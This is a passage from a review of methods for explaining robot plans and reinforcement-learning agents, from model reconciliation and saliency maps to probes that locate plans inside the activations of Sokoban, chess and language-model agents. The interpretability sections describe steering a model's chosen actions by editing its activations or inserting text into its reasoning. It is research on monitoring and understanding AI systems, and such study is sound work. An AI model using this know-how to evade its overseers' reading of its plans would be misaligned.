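One response is to ask which alternatives she is considering. The explanation then only has to show that the robot's plan is at least as good as those. If the supervisor who thinks tossing is an option asks only why Fetch doesn't drive off without tucking, the program can tell her that moving requires a tucked hand, without mentioning tossing. She can ask about tossing later if it occurs to her. Another response is to use the replanning procedure for contrastive questions, which can show her how much worse the plan would be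 with the feature she wanted.

These methods reduce the supervisor's work but don't measure it. Sreedharan and colleagues say that a systematic solution would need a model of how people reason and where they get stuck, and that researchers are far from having one.

### When nobody knows what the supervisor believes

A more basic objection is that the program can't directly observe H, which is in the supervisor's head. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the program had a copy. Later work relaxes this assumption in several ways.

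If engineers know most of H, they can mark the remaining statements as uncertain. With k uncertain statements there are 2ᵏ possible versions of H, and the program can look for one explanation that works for all of them. It only has to test two versions, the most permissive, in which actions have as few preconditions and as many useful effects as possible, and the most restrictive, in which the opposite holds. If the robot's plan is optimal in the permissive version, no other version can contain a better plan. If the plan also works in the restrictive version, it works in all of them.

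Suppose that Fetch's supervisor doesn't know that moving requires a tucked hand or that tucking also makes the robot crouch, and that she may or may not know that moving requires a crouch. An explanation that works in both cases needs two corrections, for example that moving requires a tucked hand and that tucking also makes the robot crouch. But if the program first asks her whether the robot has to crouch before it moves, one correction is enough. The program tells her that tucking also makes the robot crouch if she says yes, or that moving requires a tucked hand if she says no.

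The question needs careful wording, because "Did you know that the robot has to crouch first?" would give the fact away. A supervisor who learned it from the question could truthfully answer no. The program would then tell her only that moving requires a tucked hand, which would leave the plan looking impossible to her.

When engineers have no estimate of H, they can give other people various true statements about the robot and ask whether each step of a plan makes sense to them. A program learns to predict the answers, then searches for the set of statements that takes the least effort to communicate and should make every step acceptable. This works only if the supervisor's beliefs resemble the participants'. The method also optimises for acceptance, so a supervisor may approve a step without understanding its purpose.

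A third approach assumes that the supervisor's model is R with some facts missing. If her model contains nothing about arms or torsos, she will ask why Fetch doesn't drive straight to location 2. The program then adds to her model the smallest set of facts that rules out her suggestion. Adding "hand tucked" is enough, because Fetch's hand must be tucked before it can move and isn't tucked at the start. The explanation leaves out the torso, so she has less to think about. If she also holds false beliefs, this method can still show her why her suggestion fails, but she may need a separate explanation of why the robot's plan works.

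Sarwar extends model reconciliation to tasks that have no solution and that mix discrete actions with continuous change. The supervisor believes a plan exists, and the program has to correct whatever makes her think so. It lists possible sequences of actions and uses linear programming to find a small set of conditions that can't all hold in a sequence. For example, if a warehouse robot can't reach a shelf and return on one charge, the conflicting conditions might be the distance, the speed and the battery's capacity. The program then corrects the ones the supervisor has wrong.

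### Letting the supervisor correct the robot

All of these methods assume the robot's model is right, but the supervisor may see something the robot has missed, such as an open microwave. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the robot and the user can correct each other's models. The robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. It uses a language model to infer from the user's question the relevant difference between its model and the user's beliefs, rather than storing a model of those beliefs.

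Suppose the user asks why the robot can't pour from a thermos into a mug. The program checks for the following explanations in order:

1. The robot has no entry for the object in its database.
2. The robot can in fact perform the action now, so there is nothing to reconcile.
3. The robot knows this type of object but hasn't detected one nearby.
4. The action is blocked by a missing precondition, such as holding the thermos. If the action isn't on the list of blocked actions either, the robot was never trained to do it.

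The language model matches the user's words to the robot's symbols and writes the answer as a sentence. If the user replies that the robot is mistaken, for example because the microwave is already open, the program changes the robot's model and the blocked action becomes available. The user can't resolve every difference this way, because teaching the robot a new skill usually takes an expert.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It was right every time about whether the robot had detected an object, and 79 per cent of the time about missing preconditions. The same language model did considerably worse on both when it had the camera image but not the robot's models, which suggests that the good answers came from the robot's data rather than common sense. One of the researchers and the language model itself graded the answers. The system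 explains single actions, not why a long plan is the best one, and the researchers have not yet run a user study.

Many of the mistakes came from names in the robot's database. For example, it listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes interpreted as a shopping bag. With a short dictionary of such names, accuracy on missing preconditions rose from 79 to 92 per cent.

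A dictionary helps when the robot and the user have different names for the same cabinet, but not when the robot's model contains nothing that corresponds to the user's idea. Every form of model reconciliation has this limit. For a policy stored in a deep network, someone would first have to build a symbolic model of what the policy does and then compare that model with the supervisor's beliefs.

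## Explaining the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers explaining a learned policy usually have no symbolic model. They work instead from the network's outputs, its estimates of future reward, recordings of the agent's runs and, for some agents, a learned model of the environment. They can use these to build a decision tree that imitates the network, but most other methods keep the network and explain part of its behaviour.

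*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) pooled three surveys and counted 192 papers on explaining a whole policy and 105 on explaining single actions. Another 17 covered how training produced the policy, 11 covered which moments decided the outcome of a run, and only 3 covered what the agent was trying to achieve.

### Saliency maps as a source of guesses

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected the network's choice of action. To make one common kind, a program blurs a small patch of the image, runs the network again and measures how much its scores for the actions change. It repeats this for every patch and colours those where blurring changed the scores most.

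The map therefore accurately shows how blurring affects the network, but people usually want to know other things, such as what the agent is looking for. In the video game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A good tactic is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it. Saliency maps often highlight the area around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

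In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested whether the agent was looking for tunnels by mirroring the bricks, which moved the tunnel to the other side of the screen. If it was, the new tunnel should have lit up on the saliency map in the same way, but it didn't, even when they mirrored the ball and the paddle too. The bright patch seems to have depended on where the tunnel was. Perhaps the agent had learned something about tunnels on one side only, but the map alone could not have shown that.

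Their next test used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player's character, so the agent may have been using it to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers tampered with the display in four ways, for example by freezing the score or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's reward changed by different amounts, usually because it died early. The saliency maps stayed much the same, so the maps alone couldn't show which kind of tampering did the most harm.

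Enemies in Amidar also seemed to become more salient when they came close to the player. When the researchers measured this, they found at most a weak relationship between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their saliency.

Few researchers had run such checks. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Of these claims, 40 were proposed explanations of what the agent had learned, and only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

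Blurring produces images that the game never would, and a network may react oddly to them. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing these by changing the game itself. An engineer with a simulator can run such tests, but a supervisor who has to decide whether to stop a running agent can't, and so has only an untested hypothesis.

### Splitting the reward into parts

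A saliency map also does not show what the agent expects to gain. Q-values do, but each one combines every kind of expected reward into one number. If a racing agent swerves, its Q-values may show that swerving was the better action, but not whether it was better because it brought the car closer to the goal or because it avoided an obstacle.

In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed keeping the parts separate. Designers often build a reward by adding up several terms, such as points for a safe landing and penalties for fuel. The agent can learn one Q-value for each term *c*, and the usual Q-value is their sum:

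Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short cut through a busy aisle (action A) or go round by a quiet one (action B). It expects the following totals:

| Part of the reward | A: busy aisle | B: quiet aisle | Difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +8 | +5 | +3 |
| Collision | −3 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Energy | −1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | +1 |

The robot chooses A because A's total is higher by 1. The last column, which the researchers call a reward difference explanation, shows the trade-off behind that difference. The busy aisle is better for deliveries and saves a little energy, but it has a higher risk of collision.

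Such a list becomes hard to take in with ten or more terms, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation. The program adds up the disadvantages of the chosen action, which here total 2.5, and then adds up its advantages, from the largest down, until their sum exceeds that figure. The delivery gain of 3 alone outweighs the added collision risk, so the explanation can leave out the energy saving. If the delivery gain were only 2.2, the explanation would also have to include the energy saving of 0.5, which would bring the sum to 2.7.

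A second set contains the disadvantages that make those advantages necessary. The program adds up all the chosen advantages except the smallest, then finds the fewest disadvantages that together outweigh this sum. The table has only one chosen advantage, so the sum is 0 and the collision risk alone outweighs it.

The separate values are useful only if the agent learns them correctly. An earlier algorithm, HRA, trained each part as if that part alone controlled the agent. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. The agent reached the square directly below the treasure, then walked into a wall until the episode ended, collecting neither the gold nor the treasure. The separate values revealed the mistake. The gold value was high for any move that kept the episode going, because it was calculated as if the agent would later fetch the gold.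 The treasure value was likewise calculated as if the agent would come back for the treasure, so the total counted both prizes.

The remedy is to update every part using the same next action, a⁺, the one with the highest total. Each Q_c(s, a) then moves towards r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺). The researchers proved that the parts reach their correct values if the agent stores them in a table. In the grid, a version with neural networks also came very close to the correct values.

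Reward decomposition shows what the agent expected to gain and lose, but not how it arrived at those expectations. Ignoring discounting, a collision score of −3 could mean a 30 per cent chance of a bump with a 10-point penalty or a 3 per cent chance of an accident with a 100-point penalty, and a supervisor might accept only one of these risks. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, point out that values also don't show when the outcomes will occur. *Causal State Distillation For Explainable Reinforcement Learning* adds that the reward components don't show cause and effect inside the agent's network.

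*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment in which 124 people without AI training watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw saliency maps, some saw bars for the separate rewards, some saw both and some saw neither. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither.

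### A causal diagram drawn by hand

A planner can answer "why did you do that?" by naming the later step that depends on the action. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, sought similar answers from agents without a planning model. In their method, a person first draws a diagram showing which quantities affect which others and through which actions. In the diagram for their simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, workers make it possible to build supply depots and barracks. These buildings affect the number of army units, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the player destroys.

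The diagram has arrows but no numbers. While the agent trains, a program records what happens after each action and fits an equation to each arrow. A complete answer to "why did you build a supply depot?" would follow the arrows from the depot to the rewards. To keep answers short, the program includes only the immediate effect of the action and the quantities that directly bring reward.

To answer "why not build barracks instead?", the program also works out the chain for barracks and keeps only the differences between the two chains. In the researchers' example, the agent had one supply depot, while the best number according to the equations was three. The program answered that building a depot was more desirable because it gives more depots, and that the goal was to destroy more units and buildings. Mentioning the goal doesn't help much, because barracks lead to the same goal. The questioner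 needs to know that the agent was short of depots.

Madumal and colleagues tested the method on 120 people, who watched clips of the agent and then predicted its next action in eight new ones. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal, short version | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Names of the variables an action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
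| None | 8.53 |

The short causal explanations did significantly better than both the list of variables and no explanation, but the detailed ones did not. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people who only watched the clips had learned very little about the agent. None of the explanations significantly affected trust.

The equations describe how actions affect the game, but the network may have chosen the action for other reasons. As a check, the researchers used the equations to predict the agent's next move. The predictions were right up to 95 per cent of the time in StarCraft II but only 57 per cent for a simulated two-legged walker, whose actions are continuous. Even good predictions don't show that the agent relies on the same causes. A mistake in the hand-drawn diagram would also carry over into every answer.

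### Choosing which moments to show

A supervisor deciding whether to use an agent needs a general sense of how it behaves. Observing the agent provides only part of this, because most of what it does is routine. Watching a self-driving car in traffic for an hour, for example, gives little idea of how it will react when a pedestrian steps into the road.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, describe a program that picks out the moments when the agent's choice matters most. It gives each state an importance:

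I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

HIGHLIGHTS summarises an agent's behaviour by running it many times and showing the most important states, each with some of what happened before and after. It measures a state's importance as the difference between the agent's estimated values for the best and worst actions in that state. VIPER weights states in a similar way when it trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. A variant of HIGHLIGHTS avoids near-duplicates by comparing each new state with the most similar one already in the summary.

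In the first of two experiments, 40 people saw five-clip summaries of three Ms. Pacman agents with different amounts of training, two at a time, and chose which agent should play for them. The odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times as high with summaries of important moments as with the first clips of play, and more than twice as high as with random clips. The first clips were particularly misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best one took more risks early on. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the variant without near-duplicates helped most when the two agents were close in ability.

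People's confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. When they compared the middle agent with the best one, they chose more accurately after seeing important moments than after seeing random ones, but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't realise what it leaves out.

The importance scores come from the agent's own Q-values, so a badly trained agent may give a dangerous moment a low score, and the summary will then omit it. *I Don't Think So* (2021) also points out that two agents' summaries can look similar even when one agent is much better overall, if both act alike in the moments they rate as important. The clips also show what the agent did but not why, so viewers have to supply their own reasons.

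Some problems appear only when an agent repeats an action. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that works well, except that it plays "The Final Countdown" for 10 per cent of requests. An explanation of any single choice would reveal nothing wrong, because the song is fine, and an explanation of the whole policy would cover far too much. The researchers found no method that lets a user specify such a pattern and ask for the reason. They propose first defining a number that measures how strongly a policy shows the pattern, such as the average probability of choosing that song, but they have not yet built a method that explains the pattern.

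### What would have had to be different

A supervisor who can't retrain an agent may still be able to change its surroundings. Counterfactual explanations can help by describing what change in the surroundings would have led the agent to act differently. Saulières notes in a survey that methods for producing such explanations are under-represented in reinforcement-learning research.

If a few variables describe the state, a program can search for similar states in which the agent would act differently. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this for a simulated taxi, where the state consists of the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. Starting from the actual state, the program computes the policy's action in every state one small change away, then two changes away. It records both the smallest changes that flip the action and the connected group of states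 in which the action stays the same.

When the taxi was beside its passenger, a fully trained agent chose to pick the passenger up. It did so in just three connected states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger made it drive instead, as it should. In another state, the same agent drove south, and this choice held across 125 states. A half-trained agent drove north there, away from the passenger, and any small change led it to do something else. The answers are exact because they come from the policy itself. But someone has to choose variables that people understand, and changing a camera image one pixel at a time would not produce a useful explanation.

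Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, deal with images by using a world model. This is a network that predicts what will happen next from the current state and an action. Some agents learn one in order to practise in imagination. The researchers train a second network in reverse, so that it predicts the state that came before. They combine the two as follows:

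1. The user names the action that they expected the agent to take.
2. The forward model predicts the state which that action would have led to.
3. The reverse model works back from that state and action to an earlier state in which the action would have made sense to the agent.
4. The user compares a picture of that state with the actual one.

Suppose a warehouse robot ignores a pallet. A picture explaining this might show the same scene with a pallet of a different colour, so the user could swap the pallet without changing the policy. An engineer could check the picture by feeding it to the policy to see whether the policy chooses the expected action.

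Singh and colleagues tested the pictures on 70 people. The agent had to make coffee in a small video-game world with odd ingredients such as lava, so that participants could not work out the answers from common sense. The researchers had changed something in each of four scenarios, and the agent failed every time. All participants saw a video and four snapshots of each run. For 37 of them, chosen at random, each snapshot appeared next to a picture of what the agent had expected. Everyone then picked an object from one list of four and what had happened to it from another list of four, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

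| What the researchers had changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an object it did need | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked the way to a needed object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed a needed object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The difference was significant in every scenario. People who saw the pictures also reported less mental effort and more satisfaction, and took about as long as the others. They also expressed more trust, which is not entirely good, since the agent had failed in all four scenarios.

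This is one of the largest effects that any explanation of a learned policy has had on people, but the task suited the method. The researchers trained each agent in a single fixed layout so that any change would disrupt its behaviour. The picture of what the agent expected therefore closely resembled that layout, and participants could compare it with the image of the changed layout. An agent trained in thousands of kitchens has no single layout for such a picture to show. The reverse model also learns only from situations that arose in training, so its pictures may be poor for unusual requests. Participants only had to identify the cause of the failure, and the study did not test whether they could then correct the agent's behaviour by rearranging the room.

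### Concepts supplied by the user

When an explanation is a picture, the user has to notice what matters in it. A planner can give the reason in words because its model contains terms such as "hand tucked", but a policy that runs on camera images has no such terms. In 2022, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues proposed letting the user supply the terms. The program then builds what Singh and colleagues describe as a partial symbolic model, which represents actions and their preconditions.

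Suppose Fetch ran on a learned policy and its supervisor asked why it didn't drive straight to location 2. She gives an explanation program images with the hand tucked and images with it untucked, and does the same for "crouched" and "holding the block". The program learns to recognise each concept from these images, then tries the move in many simulated states. If the move ever succeeds when the robot isn't holding the block, holding the block can't be a precondition. After enough trials, only "hand tucked" and "crouched" remain as possible preconditions, and the program can answer that the move would have failed because the hand wasn't tucked.

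The supervisor gets the kind of answer a planner would give, without anyone writing a full planning model. But if she didn't supply the concept "hand tucked", the program can't mention it. It can only detect that none of her concepts accounts for some of the failures, and request more. The program may also misrecognise a concept in an unfamiliar image. And because it learns what the move requires by trying it, its answer justifies the tuck but doesn't show that this is why the network tucked.

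Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) also rely on concepts that people choose. For *CausalXRL*, they asked experts in strategy games which quantities matter in MicroRTS, and used counts such as the number of barracks on each side. Their program estimates how a change in one count affects each of the others while holding the rest constant, and draws an arrow wherever the effect is clear. The program draws the diagram itself, whereas Madumal and colleagues drew theirs by hand. One diagram summarises many games, and another shows the effects in a single state.

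The researchers tested the method on eight people who had each played strategy games for more than seven years. These experts correctly predicted what would happen next in a game 8 times out of 8 with the diagram for that state and 4 times out of 8 without it. The two conditions differed in more than the diagram, because without it the experts saw scores for the importance of each feature and could look back at earlier states. The researchers call the result exploratory. One expert read two arrows pointing in opposite directions as a contradiction, until the experimenter helped them see a trade-off between two kinds of unit.

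### Guessing the goal of a Ms. Pacman agent

Most of these studies compared one method with a simple baseline, each on its own task. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared four methods on the same test. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so it tried to die quickly.

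Each of 100 participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of what one agent was doing, and had to say which goal the agent was pursuing. They answered four questions for each method, then rated how well they understood the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. Random guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

| Explanation | Correct | Average rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
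| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps, in words and a chart | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| The next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the videos helped people do better than guessing for all four goals, and even then accuracy ranged from 69.3 per cent for pills and ghosts to 40.5 per cent for dots. The reward forecasts worked well only for the agent that tried to die, which people identified correctly 50.5 per cent of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the minus sign.

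Saliency maps misled participants about the agents' goals. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. For example, participants most often thought that the agent trying to die was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and networks attend to different things when pursuing the same goal, so a person who reads the map as a human player's focus will draw the wrong conclusion.

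People's ratings of their own understanding did not match their accuracy. They felt they understood a description of the next action almost as well as a video, but with the description they answered correctly about half as often. They rated the reward forecasts lowest, although these led to the second most accurate answers. Their confidence in individual answers was little better as a guide to accuracy. With saliency maps, they felt confident or very confident about nearly half of their answers, but only 24 per cent of those answers were correct. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combined important moments with reward bars, and according to Towers and colleagues, its participants were also confident but did poorly.

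The test favours methods that show an agent's behaviour beyond its next action. Saliency maps and descriptions of the next action were not designed to reveal an agent's long-term goal, and they might do better if participants had to predict its next action. Some participants found the instructions or the explanations confusing, and the researchers regret not checking that participants were still paying attention later in the survey. The agents also made occasional mistakes, which would have made their goals harder to guess.

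The success of the videos raises doubts about the value of the more elaborate methods. A video only shows people what the agent did in a similar situation and lets them draw their own conclusions. It doesn't analyse the network or give reasons. Even with the videos, people chose the wrong goal almost half the time.

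## Finding plans inside deep networks

Videos, saliency maps and reward forecasts leave the inside of a network mostly unexplored. Researchers can also study the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with each situation, so if a network makes a plan, the plan is somewhere in the activations.

A network's weights and activations aren't labeled with their meanings. This could make networks unreadable in principle, or only until someone builds the right tools. Researchers have now found whole plans in small game-playing agents, but much less in language models.

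### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. Suppose Fetch ran on a learned policy. An engineer could record its activations in thousands of situations, note each time whether the robot tucked its arm within the next three steps, and train a probe to tell the two kinds of situation apart. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

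score = w · g = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

Here g is the list of activations and w is the list of the probe's weights. A high score predicts a tuck. If the predictions are right in new situations, the activations contain information about the coming tuck.

A probe may predict an agent's plan from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that information. A complicated probe might compute the plan itself from information about the scene in the activations. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with probes trained on the raw input or on the activations of a network with random weights. Even a simple probe can rely on a side effect of the plan. If Fetch always tilts its camera down before tucking, a probe could predict the tuck from activations that control only the camera.

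An intervention changes the activations to test whether the behaviour changes too. One method adds the probe's weights to the activations, which always raises the probe's score. For example, if the activations are g = (2, 1) and the weights are w = (1, −1), the score is 1. Adding w gives (3, 0) and raises the score to 3. If Fetch now tucks its arm when it otherwise wouldn't have, those activations help to cause tucking, but if only the camera moves, they don't. Deleting a precondition from a planner's model and planning again is a similar test, except that the engineer already knows what to delete.

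### Routes in a box-pushing agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes around a grid onto four target squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without written rules or a separate model for predicting the results of its moves. Its network has three layers and runs them three times per move. Each layer keeps 32 activations for every square of the grid.

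The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible predictions were the four directions and "never". Each probe received only the 32 activations for its square, but did far better than a probe that received the square's contents.

When the researchers drew the answers as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels, the arrows first traced a short, blocked route, then switched to a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded routes came closer to what it eventually did.

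To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route to the goal, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights.

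| Layer | Agent walks the long way | Same, random weights | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes' weights worked much more often than the random weights in every layer, except for boxes in layer 1, where the gap was smaller. The random weights sometimes worked, but their success varied widely from one set to another.

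These levels were handmade and fairly simple. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar agent with 1.29 million weights on standard difficult levels. Their probe for boxes predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Their results also show how misleading a probe can be without an intervention:

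| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1 score out of 100) | Agent made the particular move the researchers chose | Agent made at least one of the alternative moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where boxes will go | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Where the agent will go | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The last column allows for pushes that would jam a box, which the agent tends to avoid even when an intervention favours them. The probe predicted the agent's own path fairly well, but changing the activations the probe relied on rarely changed where the agent went. Bush and colleagues had more success changing the agent's path, but they intervened on several squares of an easy level at once, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues intervened only on the current square.

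### From the route to the rules behind it

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use probes. Instead, the researchers inspected all 96 of the network's channels by hand. A channel is one of a layer's 32 activations, viewed across the whole grid. Some channels can be read directly. For example, one is high on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. The researchers identified 59 channels that hold the planned routes, but couldn't label 21 others.

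Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step lowered the agent's success rate by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 chosen at random from the 59 lowered it by 41.3 per cent.

They also worked out much of how the network builds a route:

1. The picture of the level activates squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Learned filters extend each route one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and favour straight lines over turns.
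3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same filters carry these back along the route and erase the part that leads nowhere.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The filters contain some of the action effects that a planning model would list, such as that pushing a box right moves it one square right. The researchers checked their understanding by strengthening the filters by a factor of 1.4, which enabled an agent trained on 10-by-10 grids to solve a 40-by-40 level. They found the same filters in four other networks.

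The channels don't record the length of a route. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that one joins up first, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one. This would be hard to discover from the agent's reward function. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training, so a reviewer might assume that it compares the lengths of routes.

It is less clear whether the agent searches as a planner does. Bush and colleagues thought its method strongly resembled a search from both ends. The 2024 study found no stored values for competing plans and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't compare whole plans before choosing. Later work found that partial routes suppress each other, which could let the agent choose without such values.

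### A chess network that overrides its own solution

Sokoban agents are tiny by current standards. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) had already looked for plans in the 109-million-weight network that suggests moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines this network with a search program, but they studied the network without it. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't.

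In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A probe could predict White's second move in such puzzles with 92 per cent accuracy before White had made the first move. A probe on a network with random weights was 15 per cent accurate.

For the intervention, the researchers ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied the activations for one square into its run on the original board. Copying the activations for the square where White's second move would land reduced the chance of the right first move, on average, by the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. Most other squares had far smaller effects. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of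 play, though this depends heavily on the position.

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the network got right, whereas Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied ones it got wrong. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's final, move-choosing stage to the activations after each layer, to see which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, nearly half of which end in checkmate, the winning move ranked first at some earlier layer but not in the final output.

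The look-ahead was working normally in these cases, and a probe could still predict the later move with up to 79 per cent accuracy. But 87 per cent of the puzzles require a sacrifice, and the last layers favour cautious moves. When the researchers adjusted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjustment corrected 519 wrong answers but made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

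Anyone who found the plan in this network's earlier layers would have predicted the wrong move. A classical planner doesn't have this problem because it returns the plan its search finds.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

In 2025, Anthropic reported that its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans many words ahead when it writes poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Researchers found activity representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When they suppressed this activity, the model often ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words before it. When they inserted activity representing "green", the model could end the line with "green", even though it doesn't rhyme.

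In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out that this evidence came from a few examples in one closed model, and that the tools behind it require a lot of computation. They tried a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. To steer a model from rhymes in "-ing" to rhymes in "-ight", they averaged its activations over many first lines of each kind, subtracted the "-ing" average from the "-ight" average, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single position near the end of the line. After a first line ending in "wing", one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with steering it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

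Most models produced the new rhyme about as reliably as they normally rhyme. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, which suggests that the models were preparing for it. The researchers then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Something similar happened when models answered questions. Steering a model towards a different noun also affected whether it wrote "a" or "an" before the noun.

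These experiments show that models can prepare for a later word without writing down a plan. But a plan for the rhyme at the end of the next line is very small compared with the plan an agent needs to edit software for hours.

### An agent that walks into walls

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model, gpt-oss-20b, on a task closer to Sokoban. The model had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a 9-by-9 grid. At each step it received a text map, wrote out its reasoning and chose a direction. Probes trained on its activations from before it reasoned always identified correctly whether it had the key and whether the door was open, even in situations left out of their training. They located the agent to within one square 95.5 per cent of the time.

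The researchers then estimated how much the model valued each state from the moves it made, and compared its chosen action with the best one available given the decoded information:

gap = (expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the chosen action)

Across 3,194 decisions, reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, so the model's actions fitted the decoded information better, even though the probes became less accurate. In three cases, the model's output correctly described a wall blocking its way, but the model still walked into it.

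The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimated values predict the model's actions poorly. In new situations they correctly predicted 29 per cent of its actions before reasoning and 45 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions.

From activations near the end of a stretch of reasoning, the researchers could predict fairly well how settled the model's choice was. But when they edited those activations to steer the choice, they got the intended action only 3.6 per cent of the time, the same rate as with a random change. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 pieces of text with those from another decision worked in 20.8 per cent of cases. Editing the text was much more effective. When the researchers inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it in 62.5 per cent of cases where it had been almost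 certain of its first choice, and in every case where it had been less than 70 per cent sure. The researchers tested only a few kinds of edit, so the activations that determine the choice may be elsewhere.

### Testing the tools on models that mislead

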